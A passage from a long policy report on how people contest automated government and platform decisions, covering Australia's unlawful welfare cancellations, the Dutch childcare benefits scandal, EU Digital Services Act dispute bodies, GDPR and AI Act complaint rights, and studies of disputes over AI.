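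A jobseeker was badly placed to raise that question. If she complained that the penalty was unfair, staff would probably have treated the complaint as a dispute about her excuse. To get the software changed, the decision-maker who heard her would have had to persuade managers at Services Australia, who would have had to convince DEWR's policy team. That team would probably have consulted its lawyers before instructing the programmers. This is an organisational distance of at least three. An appeal was no more promising. Carney estimated that Robodebt led to one tribunal case for every 2,000 debts, and at that rate 985 cancellations would have produced about half a case.

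### How the error came to light

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. No complaint or audit had revealed it, and the Ombudsman's two investigations came later.

DEWR's own checks did find other faults. In April 2020 its IT staff discovered that the software was keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long. This fault and a similar one affected 1,165 people, and the repairs caused a third fault, which affected 73. Such checks can reveal software that breaks its business rules, but not software that follows an unlawful rule. Services Australia's quality checks were also unlikely to catch such a rule, because staff assumed automatic cancellation was lawful.

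Welfare groups had warned about automated penalties from the beginning, including during the parliamentary inquiry into the 2022 changes. They were right about the danger, but their warnings did not lead officials to this error. In December 2024, the Australian Council of Social Service told the Ombudsman about possibly unlawful cancellations, nine days after DEWR had briefed his office.

After the lawyers' warning, DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice. It received a draft of the advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July without announcing it. If the cancellations were spread evenly over time, about 350 of the 985 happened after the warning. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have acted soon after the draft arrived.

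This was still quicker than Robodebt, which continued for 15 months after Clayton Utz's draft. DEWR also stopped without losing a court case. But the royal commission had reported only two months before the lawyers' warning, so officials had good reason to act quickly.

### Suspensions that the tribunal cannot review

DEWR then hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the whole system. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found much wider problems than the one the lawyers had noticed. Carney gives the audit's figures for one quarter.

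| One quarter | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to the requirements | 641,135 | |
| Received demerits | 192,915 | 30.1% |
| Had a payment suspended | 194,670 | 30.4% |

By comparison, the unlawful cancellations averaged about 110 a quarter. Deloitte could not confirm that the system's penalties had a sound legal basis. This does not mean every suspension was wrong, and people normally get the money back once they comply. But the payment is below the poverty line, so even a short delay can leave someone unable to pay for food or rent. According to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*, none of the countries Deloitte compared with Australia (New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden) relied on high automation.

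Carney points out that demerits and suspensions do not count as decisions the tribunal can review. Most of the people the system penalises therefore cannot use the rebuilt appeal route and can only complain to their provider or the government. The Ombudsman found the official information on how to complain vague and incoherent.

The Ombudsman also found that officials overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions. In 61% of the overturned decisions about missed tasks, the reason was newly disclosed information. A reversal may therefore mean that the first decision-maker lacked information, as with American insurers, but here the providers were partly to blame because their records were often minimal. The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR tell providers about overturned decisions so that they could learn from them. He told it to stop rating providers "moderate" on criteria for which it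 had too little data.

By December 2025, 604 of the 964 people whose payments DEWR had unlawfully cancelled had received compensation, averaging about $1,445. The Ombudsman judged the process unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove their losses.

### Which repairs have worked

The reforms have been most successful at reducing secrecy. Robbie (2025), in *A-G moves to streamline tribunal processes with new legislation*, reported that the new tribunal had published 5,146 decisions in its first 11 months. That is fewer than one in ten of the cases it finishes, but the important ones should be among them. The apportionment dispute went from the tribunal to a final High Court ruling in under 22 months, and the department's position was public for most of that time. The new tribunal deserves only part of the credit, because the parties had agreed on a test case before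 it opened.

Kyrou notes that Australia has had no maladministration on Robodebt's scale since the reforms. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because less than two years have passed. The cancellations are not a fair test of the new tribunal, because they stopped three months before it opened, but they do show the limits of any route that starts with an appeal. Carney compares using individual appeals against mass automated errors to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with a child's popgun.

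In August 2026 DEWR said it intended to restart two paused penalties on 26 October and return the whole framework to operation by early 2027. One cancels payments for people who do not reconnect with their provider within four weeks. The software had been starting the four weeks too early, and Economic Justice Australia, a welfare law group, estimated that this had put about 310,000 people at risk of cancellation. DEWR also expected to publish a draft of the Digital Protections Framework, the safeguards Parliament had ordered in 2022 for automated decisions about jobseekers.

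The royal commission recommended a law on automated decisions across government, and a body with the power to audit them. The government consulted on a law in November 2024 but, according to Carney, had not proposed one by early 2026. Its consultation paper left out the audit body. Such a body could have compared the cancellation software with the amended law in April 2022, without waiting for a jobseeker to appeal.

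## Objections in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefit in 2014 saw at once that something was wrong, and 232 of them sent the tax authority 390 objections. But officials already suspected these parents of fraud, so they gave the objections little weight.

### How a small fault could cost a year's benefit

The Dutch government has paid a childcare allowance since 2005. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the policy, and the tax authority pays the allowance in advance and settles the amount the following year. The allowance depends on income and childcare costs, and parents pay the rest of those costs. Poorer parents receive the most, so they have the most to repay if the tax authority reclaims it.

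When the tax authority found a fault, such as a missing signature or a partly unpaid contribution, it reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, calls this the "all or nothing" approach. In an invented example, a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the allowance covers 90%, or €10,800. She pays only €11,700 of the bill, so the authority reclaims the full €10,800.

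| | All or nothing | In proportion to what she paid |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance received | €10,800 | €10,800 |
| Allowance due | €0 | €10,530 |
| Amount to repay | €10,800 | €270 |

If officials also decided she had acted with malice or gross negligence, she had to repay the debt in 24 monthly instalments of €450, whatever her income. If she fell behind, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

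The law did not explicitly require any of this. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised the tax authority that it could set a lower allowance and should judge each case on its merits. He considered the strict reading no more than "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading anyway because it believed it was dealing with fraud. Parliament had also passed the benefits law without a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions. Advisers at the Council of State had recommended one in 2004, but the cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the benefits system to run mechanically.

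### What the risk model did

In 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. The government responded by checking more applications before paying. Software selected them with a risk model that used several dozen indicators and was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Staff then examined these applications by hand and could ask for more documents.

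The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model was discriminatory. At least from March 2016 to October 2018, one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International called this racial profiling in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. It added that the staff who reviewed high-risk applications got no explanation of the score, so they couldn't have told a parent what to disprove.

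Popular accounts often blame this model for the whole scandal, but people made most of the harmful decisions.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| To have no hardship clause | Cabinet and parliament |
| To reclaim a whole year's allowance for a small fault | Tax authority, with the courts' approval |
| Which individual applications to check | Learning risk model |
| Whether a chosen application was in order | Staff |
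| To stop payments to all of a childcare agency's clients | Staff, after an anti-fraud team's investigation |
| Whether a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence | Staff |

The 232 families came under suspicion because they used the same childminding agency. The anti-fraud team had received reports of possible abuse, and inspectors visited 20 childminders and examined the agency's books. Investigators and prosecutors found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the tax authority pursued the parents anyway.

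Removing the model would have protected some foreign parents from unfair checks. But in the example, a parent who came under suspicion another way would still have owed the full €10,800. Under a proportionate rule, she would have owed €270, even after a biased check.

### From the first letter to a decision

van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), in *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, investigated what happened to the 232 families on behalf of the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government. By law, the tax authority had to ask parents for evidence and then send a reminder. Only after that could it suspend payments on a reasonable suspicion, or end them if it had established that they were unlawful.

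On 9 July 2014, the Dutch tax authority recorded in its system that the allowance would end on 1 September. Only then did it ask parents for documents. It told the Ombudsman that asking earlier would have given parents a chance to "create" evidence.

The first letter went out on 15 July, when many families were on holiday, and did not mention the right to object. Parents then took their papers to a tax office, where one clerk noted that a couple's documents looked correct. In October the authority wrote that parents had not proved they had paid for all the hours of care, but it did not say which payments were in doubt. One parent who asked what was missing kept receiving the same general list.

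Families could in theory have reapplied from September. But the computer rejected any application starting on 1 September, because it had stored that date as the end of the old claim. The authority said it would have accepted one starting on 2 September, but the parents' lawyer disputes this. The authority deliberately did not tell parents about this option because it doubted their existing claims.

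The authority had at most 18 weeks to rule on an objection. By November 2016 it had missed the deadline in 160 of the 390 cases, by 18 months on average. According to the lawyer, staff asked for documents that she or her clients had already sent once or twice. They also wanted proof that parents had paid for childcare from September to December, but most could not afford it after the authority stopped their allowance. Even parents who eventually won could not get the allowance for those months.

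The authority had decided 344 objections by then and upheld 51% of them. Van den Berg and colleagues attribute these objections to all 232 parents, whereas the Medicare appeals came from a small minority. The 51% counts objections rather than families, and some may have succeeded because a missing document turned up. But it fits badly with senior tax officials' assumption that 80% of the parents in such groups were in the wrong. The parliamentary inquiry found no figures to support that assumption.

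### Why an objection counted for little

Suppose an official believes that 80 out of 100 parents are cheating. He expects 18 of the 20 honest parents to object, and also 60 of the 80 cheats, who have money to lose. He would then expect 18 of the 78 objections to come from honest parents, so an objection only raises his estimate of the chance that a parent is honest from 20% to 23%.

An official can reasonably give little weight to a parent's claim that she is innocent, because anyone can make it. Documents should be better evidence, but their value depends on how easily he thinks they can be forged. If he thinks one cheat in 20 could produce convincing bank statements, he expects them from 18 honest parents and three cheats, so a parent who has them is 86% likely to be honest. If he thinks half of the cheats could forge them, he expects them from 30 cheats, and the figure falls to 38%. An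 official who expects forgery can therefore read a complete file and still think the parent is probably guilty.

The remedy for forged documents is to check them, for instance by comparing the payments with the agency's records. The Ombudsman's investigators pointed out that people can forge evidence at any stage of a case, so the risk of forgery did not justify ending payments before asking for evidence.

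### How the courts confirmed the strict rule

A parent whose objection was rejected could go to court, and finally to the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases. She might not have had all the evidence in court. The House of Representatives inquiry found that officials had supplied information selectively to achieve particular legal or political results, including when compiling court files.

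In 2011 the Council ruled in a housing benefit case that the law did not allow the tax authority to waive or reduce what it reclaimed. Two years later the Council rejected the appeal of a woman who said that repaying her childcare allowance had caused her serious financial hardship. It reasoned that the law made her liable for the whole amount, so the tax authority had no power to waive it. The hardship clause that the Council's advisers had recommended in 2004 might have given the authority that power.

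The tax authority had gone to court partly to get its strict reading confirmed. In late 2012, officials advised Frans Weekers, the state secretary (a junior minister) responsible for the authority, not to reclaim every year's allowance from one group of parents. After the Council upheld full repayment that December, they told him he had no other legal option. Each time a parent lost, the authority gained another ruling to cite against the next one. Its wins showed that judges agreed with its reading of the law, but not that the reading was correct. Officials in the Robodebt scheme ignored rulings against them, whereas the Dutch officials could truthfully say they were following the courts.

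On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its interpretation of the law, although Parliament had not amended the relevant provisions. It held that a parent who had paid part of the costs could receive part of the allowance, and that the tax authority had to avoid disproportionate harm. The court relied on the severe effects on families and cited reports by the Ombudsman and a government advisory council. Appeals had described the same hardship for years without persuading the court.

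It is debatable whether the court could have done this earlier. The law professor Bert Marseille told the inquiry that the Council should have admitted its earlier reading of the childcare law was wrong. He accused it of having "wilfully adopted a position of helplessness". But he agreed that the separate provision on repayment was strict. If he is right on both points, the judges could not have forgiven a debt but could have made it much smaller by recognising what the parent had paid.

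### Warnings from inside and outside

The Council did rule for one of the 232 families before then, on 8 March 2017, and condemned the way the authority had stopped the payments. Sandra Palmen, the benefits department's technical coordinator, wrote a memo about the case five days later. She said the department had acted reprehensibly and advised it to compensate the parents. She also asked how it could have ignored objections for two years.

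The management team discussed the memo the next day, but only how to proceed, not its contents. Officials again asked for documents at meetings with the parents' lawyer that spring. The department's director, Gerard Blankestijn, did not mention the memo when he briefed ministers on the Ombudsman's report. He told the inquiry that the memo was "simply a recommendation". Parliament received a version without the most important passages in October 2020. It received the full text only after a member had read those passages aloud at a hearing.

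The Ombudsman's report of August 2017 also called for an apology and compensation. Eric Wiebes, by then the state secretary, wrote to his officials that "we should not be too humble". In September he told parliament there was no evidence that stopping the payments had caused unnecessary serious harm, an answer he later described as idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, agreed to apologise only to parents who turned out to be entitled to the allowance, and left them to apply for damages themselves. He and senior officials believed that the case was isolated and that a change of procedure in 2016 had solved the problem.

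By August 2019 officials knew of 8,405 parents in similar investigations, of whom 4,527 still had tax or benefit debts. They advised Snel not to suspend collection for everyone, partly because people might conclude that the authority had made mistakes in those cases too. He followed the advice and later said he hadn't yet known how similar the cases were. Under pressure from parliament, he suspended collection that November.

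Some warnings failed without anyone overruling them. In late 2014 tax officials suggested reclaiming only the contribution a parent had failed to pay. They thought this required a change in the law, but officials at Social Affairs, which was responsible for the law, did not want one. Neither group gave ministers a concrete proposal. Weekers and Wiebes also complained that a "layer of loam" in the tax authority kept information from reaching them, though the inquiry noted that ministers had not asked probing questions.

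The authority also had a financial reason to distrust claims. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recover the cost each year by reducing incorrect payments. Money wrongly withheld from honest parents could also help meet that target.

### Findings and compensation

The 2020 inquiry blamed the administration, the legislature and the courts for breaching basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned over the inquiry's report. A second inquiry in 2024 found that officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The second inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again.

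Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority judged 25,000 to 35,000 people to have acted with malice or gross negligence. The government later checked a random sample of these judgements and could not justify 94% of them. The figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record a proper reason or explain it to the parent, so it does not show how many of the people were honest. But it is strong evidence that the authority had punished people without establishing what they had done.

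Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. The government had finished nearly all its full assessments of parents' cases by the end of 2025, but many parents are still waiting to be paid for additional damage. They can claim it through a government website or tell their story to SGH, a foundation started by Princess Laurentien. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five choose the foundation, although an offer takes about three times as long as through the website. Perhaps parents would rather explain themselves to somebody else after officials disbelieved them for years.

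SGH completes about 300 claims a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In the 15 months from October 2026 to that deadline, SGH would complete about 4,500 claims at its current pace and over 10,000 at the required one. The cost to the state may also rise, because a court in The Hague held it liable in November 2026 for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti's questions to the government, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

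The government had doubted parents without checking their accounts, and its compensation scheme may have made the opposite mistake. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, according to NL Times (2026). The ministry replied that it could not know the number without reassessing every file. It explained that officials had assumed their records of letters were incomplete, and so had believed parents who said they never received one. This was a humane choice after what had happened, but it meant officials accepted what these parents said without checking it.

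### What an algorithm register leaves out

Partly in response to the scandal, Dutch public bodies have begun publishing registers of the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested how much one city's register reveals about Avola, a program that advises caseworkers on who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies legal rules written into it and does not use machine learning.

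The researchers worked with four city officials, two employees of a municipal ombudsman and two people from civil society groups. Six of the eight took part in workshops where they added missing people, institutions and complaint routes to a map of the system. Using a method from industrial safety engineering, the researchers then listed the harms to prevent, traced how instructions and feedback passed between the people involved, and looked for points where a failure to act could lead to one of those harms.

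In one of their scenarios, a city database has outdated information about a claimant, so Avola wrongly advises refusal. The caseworker accepts the advice because the program seems to just apply the law. The claimant complains, and the city sends her complaint to the caseworker responsible for her file. He may correct her case, but unless someone compares her complaint with others, nobody will ask the developer to fix the fault.

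This scenario is hypothetical, and the study did not find that Avola had wrongly refused anyone, but the city would have had trouble noticing if it had. The city's assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights stated that it did not track error measures. When asked how it measured errors, the city answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. It can't know that without counting them. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may have tested Avola more carefully, since they did not interview its developers.

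They did not interview welfare claimants either, and eight people discussing one program in one city cannot show how common these problems are. The ombudsman's staff also doubted that a map of institutions helped much in understanding what happens to a claimant. One of them said that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

The register showed that the city had assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights, but not what the assessments had found. To see the findings, a claimant would have to file a freedom of information request, which the civil society participants thought few citizens would do. Even if she filed one, she would find no error rate to support her complaint.

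## Laws that give people a right to complain

If Facebook removes a user's photo, European Union (EU) law entitles her to an explanation without a freedom of information request. She can complain to the company for free and take the dispute to an outside body if she disagrees with the answer. The EU has made the largest attempt to create complaint routes by law, and one of its laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA), now has two years of results.

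The DSA's complaint system and dispute bodies are for users of online platforms, which publish material that users supply. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the European Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines, those that 10% of the EU population visit each month, while national authorities supervise the rest. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services it supervises, but as a search engine, so someone who gets a bad answer from ChatGPT can't use the complaint system or the dispute bodies.

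### How a removed photo comes back

In December 2025 a Czech photographer of artistic nudes disputed Facebook's removal of a photo in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the outcome, and the DSA sets out the stages such a case can go through.

The platform must first tell the user, in a statement of reasons, what it did, which rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision. The duty also covers posts that the platform leaves up but shows to fewer people. Without a notice, the user might think that people saw the post and didn't like it.

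She then has at least six months to complain to the platform. The platform may use software to help with her complaint, but not to decide it alone, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decision. If the platform rejects her complaint, she can go to a certified dispute body or to court. The photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin. It decided that Meta should restore the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

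Most people who complain go no further than the platform itself. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which had reversed 30% of them. That is almost 50 million reversals, far more than Medicare Advantage patients win. People are clearly using this route, though losing a post usually matters much less than losing a month of nursing care.

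As with the Medicare appeals, the 30% covers only the decisions that users challenged, out of billions that platforms make each year.

The ban on purely automated replies is also easier to comply with than it sounds. Over two years, 165 million appeals come to about 226,000 a day. If each took three minutes, roughly 1,600 people working seven-hour shifts could handle them for all the platforms together. Human reviewers can keep up with appeals only because so few people appeal, though *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) argues that they can never keep up with machines. Three minutes also may not be enough to understand a joke in another language.

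A complaint is also of little use if the user can't say what is wrong. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's appeal systems broke the DSA because Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their objections or attach evidence. If that is right, the photographer could not have used Meta's appeal form to point out the blurring. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaching duties unrelated to appeals.

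Users are also limited in what they can contest. According to the Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, not the law. A user can argue that Facebook misapplied its nudity rule, but the company wrote the rule and can rewrite it. A user who complains that her feed makes her angry has no particular decision to appeal.

### Disputes outside the company

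Eleven certified bodies now hear disputes about platforms' decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, which publishes some of the fullest figures, first checks that a dispute is within its remit and contains enough information. It then asks the platform for the post or, for a suspended account, the last post that broke the rules. Its staff judge whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default.

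The newer column below combines figures from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) and EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The two periods overlap by six months.

| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | over 24,000 | 43,000 |
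| Eligible disputes | 12,400 | over 19,600 |
| Decisions after seeing the content | 2,907 | nearly 5,000 |
| Share of those overturned | 59% | 74% |

Use of the dispute bodies is growing quickly, but platforms' own systems still receive about 1,900 appeals for every dispute that reaches the centre. Many people don't know the bodies exist. The centre received 23 cases on its first day, according to its chief executive's Tech Policy Press article, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*.

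The overturn rate depends on who complains and about what. In the earlier period, 1,433 of the 2,907 reviewed decisions concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. For posts that a platform had removed, it disagreed in 52% of cases.

Scams explain part of the later rise. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* reports that the centre found a breach of the platform's rules in 86% of over 1,000 disputes about suspected scams that platforms had left up. If there were 1,000 such cases among 5,000 reviewed decisions, the rate for everything else was 71%. So most of the rise from 59% must have another cause, possibly worse moderation or better-chosen disputes.

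The centre's biggest problem is that it usually can't see what it is supposed to judge. In the year to March 2026, it made 7,378 of its decisions, or 72%, by default. These decisions count as wins for the user, but they do not show that the platform was wrong. If the centre had combined them with the cases it reviewed, it could have reported an overturn rate of 88%.

Disputes about suspended accounts fare worst. People sent more than 5,000 eligible ones, but the centre received enough material to decide fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in about a third of those. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, and some sent only the short description from the user's profile. Google supplied two of the more than 850 items the centre requested in the year to September 2026. YouTube, which Google owns, had earlier said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing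 users' data, according to Black Belt News Network. That objection may be fair, but it doesn't explain why other companies also send so little.

Even a reasoned ruling does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues give figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where some of them work.

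| User Rights, 2025 | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the platform ended up following the recommendation | nearly 90% | about 13% |
| Cases where the complainant got what she wanted | 69% | under 7% |

The route evidently can work, since it does with TikTok. But Facebook and Instagram accounted for 82% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe in the year to March 2026. If Meta treats the two bodies alike, most people who use this route have a poor chance of getting their post or account back. The centre still gets no consistent information about what platforms do with its decisions.

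Meta has considered the user's case and overruled her when it reads a ruling and leaves the post down. But if a platform doesn't send the post to the centre, nobody outside the company has properly reviewed the case, even though the user gets a letter saying she has won. The centre says it gets messages every week from people frustrated by this.

Early settlement has been more promising. User Rights forwards the complainant's explanation to the platform and asks it to reconsider, which settled 35.8% of its completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

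The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, concluded that the system is operating but depends on cooperation. The problems it examined included how platforms tell users about the dispute bodies, how they share information and whether they carry out decisions. The Commission had held a workshop on these rules with the largest platforms the month before. That seems a mild response to a company that hands over two items out of 850, although the Commission says it is still supervising.

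### Who should pay for a dispute

All eleven bodies are free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) object in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this arrangement rewards quantity over quality. They draw on experience with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms, so they are close to the companies that pay.

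The supporters' best evidence is an experiment that helped inspire the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a laboratory game and found that outside dispute settlement made the platform's decisions more accurate. But in the game, rulings were binding, complainants paid a fee that they got back only if they won, and the platform paid only when it lost. The final DSA made rulings non-binding and allowed only a nominal fee. Users choose which body to go to, so any body that charges loses business to those that don't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it, and Hungary cut its fee of about €10 to zero in March 2026.

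In an invented example, a user values her post at €20 and pays a €10 fee to file a dispute, which is refunded if she wins. With an 80% chance of winning, she can expect to gain €14 by filing (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10). With a 20% chance, she can expect to lose €4, so she does not file. This is the effect that Fiala and Husovec wanted. But if the post is worth only €2 to her, she can expect to lose 40 cents even with an 80% chance of winning. A fault that did €2 of harm to each of a million people might then produce no disputes.

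The figures so far don't show a large number of hopeless disputes. Appeals Centre Europe's overturn rate rose as its caseload grew, but this is weak evidence because the kinds of case also changed. Sullivan and colleagues have a stronger case for a proper study, because a body that is paid to handle disputes and chosen by users has some reason to be generous to them. Platforms can also lower their bills by reversing obvious mistakes sooner.

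### Decisions made entirely by machine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also covers decisions outside social media. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

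The article applies to simple rules as well as machine learning. It would have covered a European version of Robodebt wherever no official took part in the decision, and the government would then have needed a law with suitable safeguards to run the scheme.

The obvious weakness is the word "solely", because a company can put a clerk at the end of the process and say a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman denied a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA said it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

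In February 2025 the court ruled on what a person can learn about an automated decision against them. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. One useful explanation would be how different data would have changed the result.

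These rights are strong on paper, but companies don't have to publish how many people use Article 22 or how many decisions they change as a result. This makes its effect much harder to judge than the DSA's.

### The AI Act's complaint rules

The EU's AI Act adds three provisions related to complaints. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as the Robodebt system.

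| Provision | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Makes providers of high-risk systems collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life | In force since August 2026, but tied to postponed rules |
| Article 85, complaints | Lets anyone report a suspected breach of the Act to the authority that supervises the market | In force since August 2026 |
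| Article 86, explanation | Gives a person seriously affected by a decision an explanation of the system's role in it | In force since August 2026, but tied to postponed rules |

High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit and welfare. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The three articles are in a different part of the Act from the postponed rules, but Articles 72 and 86 concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed. A lender could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027, so a rejected borrower would do better to rely on the GDPR for now.

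Article 85 is weaker than its title suggests. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the Act doesn't guarantee the complainant a remedy or even a decision on her case.

Article 72 comes closest to requiring what the cook's agency failed to do, because it makes a provider look across many cases for signs that its system is going wrong. The data can come from the organisations using the system or from other sources, but the article doesn't require it to include complaints. A provider might rely only on error rates measured on its own test data.

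### A right to reach a person

All these rights assume that a complaint eventually reaches a person. In July 2026 hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account, and the company's chatbot offered to connect her to a human. When she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer. This happened four times, according to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026).

Several American states have passed laws on human review, but only for decisions they consider important. Since 2025, California has barred health plans from denying care based solely on an algorithm. Utah and Georgia passed versions in 2026, and from 2027 Georgia will require a human to review and approve every denial. Colorado's law takes effect in January 2027 and covers more kinds of decision. It gives people a right to review by a trained person with the power to overturn the result.

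None of this would have helped Pollick, who had lost $125 and needed customer service. In 2024 the White House promised a federal rule that would let bank customers reach a person by pressing one button, but the regulator never proposed it.

Spain went further in December 2025, passing a law that forbids large companies, and companies that provide basic services such as energy and telephones, from relying only on automated customer service. Customers can ask for a person, and the law sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt, so nobody can yet say whether the law works.

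The objection to a right to reach a person is its cost. Companies introduced chatbots to save on staff, and customers may end up paying for the staff to return. That would be easier to defend if reaching an employee also got the problem solved, but the right does not guarantee this. The airline passenger in Davies's example reached a gate attendant at once, but the attendant could do nothing. Colorado's requirement that the reviewer be able to change the decision addresses this problem better than a limit on waiting times does.

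### What happens when people contest AI

Many disputes over AI don't follow any official route. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of the organisations responsible for an AI system. They found the disputes through a database of AI incidents, earlier research and news reports, and reconstructed what happened from court documents and official statements.

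Four kinds of challenger appear in these cases. Individuals mostly complain or sue over harm they have already suffered. Public-interest groups take up harms spread over many people and can coordinate lawsuits or run campaigns. Unions, professional bodies and employees sometimes object before any harm has occurred. Regulators also bring challenges, especially when gaps in the law keep them from simply giving orders. The routes include direct appeals to the organisation, complaints to regulators, lawsuits and street protests. Pi and colleagues do not count how often each group or route appears, and their sample would not support such a count.

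They sort the ways in which organisations resisted into six types.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada said its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" |
| Denying or playing down harm | An executive at an eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a New York firm |
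| Defending the system | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an algorithm for grading school-leavers "robust" |
| Withholding information | Idaho claimed its formula for setting Medicaid budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted auditing its algorithm |

Several of these defences failed. A court rejected Clearview's argument, and the UK government dropped the grading algorithm. But challenging such defences takes time and money, and the organisation usually has more of both than the person complaining.

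Four of the disputes ended within a year, including the one over British grades. In each, people could see the harm, knew who had caused it, and could point to an easy alternative, such as teachers' own assessments. The Idaho case has lasted 14 years. When Idaho refused to reveal its formula, the plaintiffs argued instead that the state had given them no fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a replacement in 2017, but the state hadn't fully introduced it by 2026.

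Pi and colleagues conclude that carrying out a ruling is a separate stage that needs its own pressure. The figures for Meta are consistent with this. The study relies on disputes that became public, and an organisation that fixes a fault the day somebody reports it rarely makes the news. The study therefore leaves out quiet complaints and probably includes too many bitter fights.

### Whether individual rights can fix a shared error

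Clyde's deeper criticism is that human review corrects individual decisions but leaves the system unchanged. A company can satisfy the law by opening a review department without asking whether it should be using the software. Even if a conscientious reviewer at the cook's agency had upheld every complaint, the 940 people who never complained would still have nothing. Arkansas did much the same when it paid plaintiffs what it owed them but kept the algorithm.

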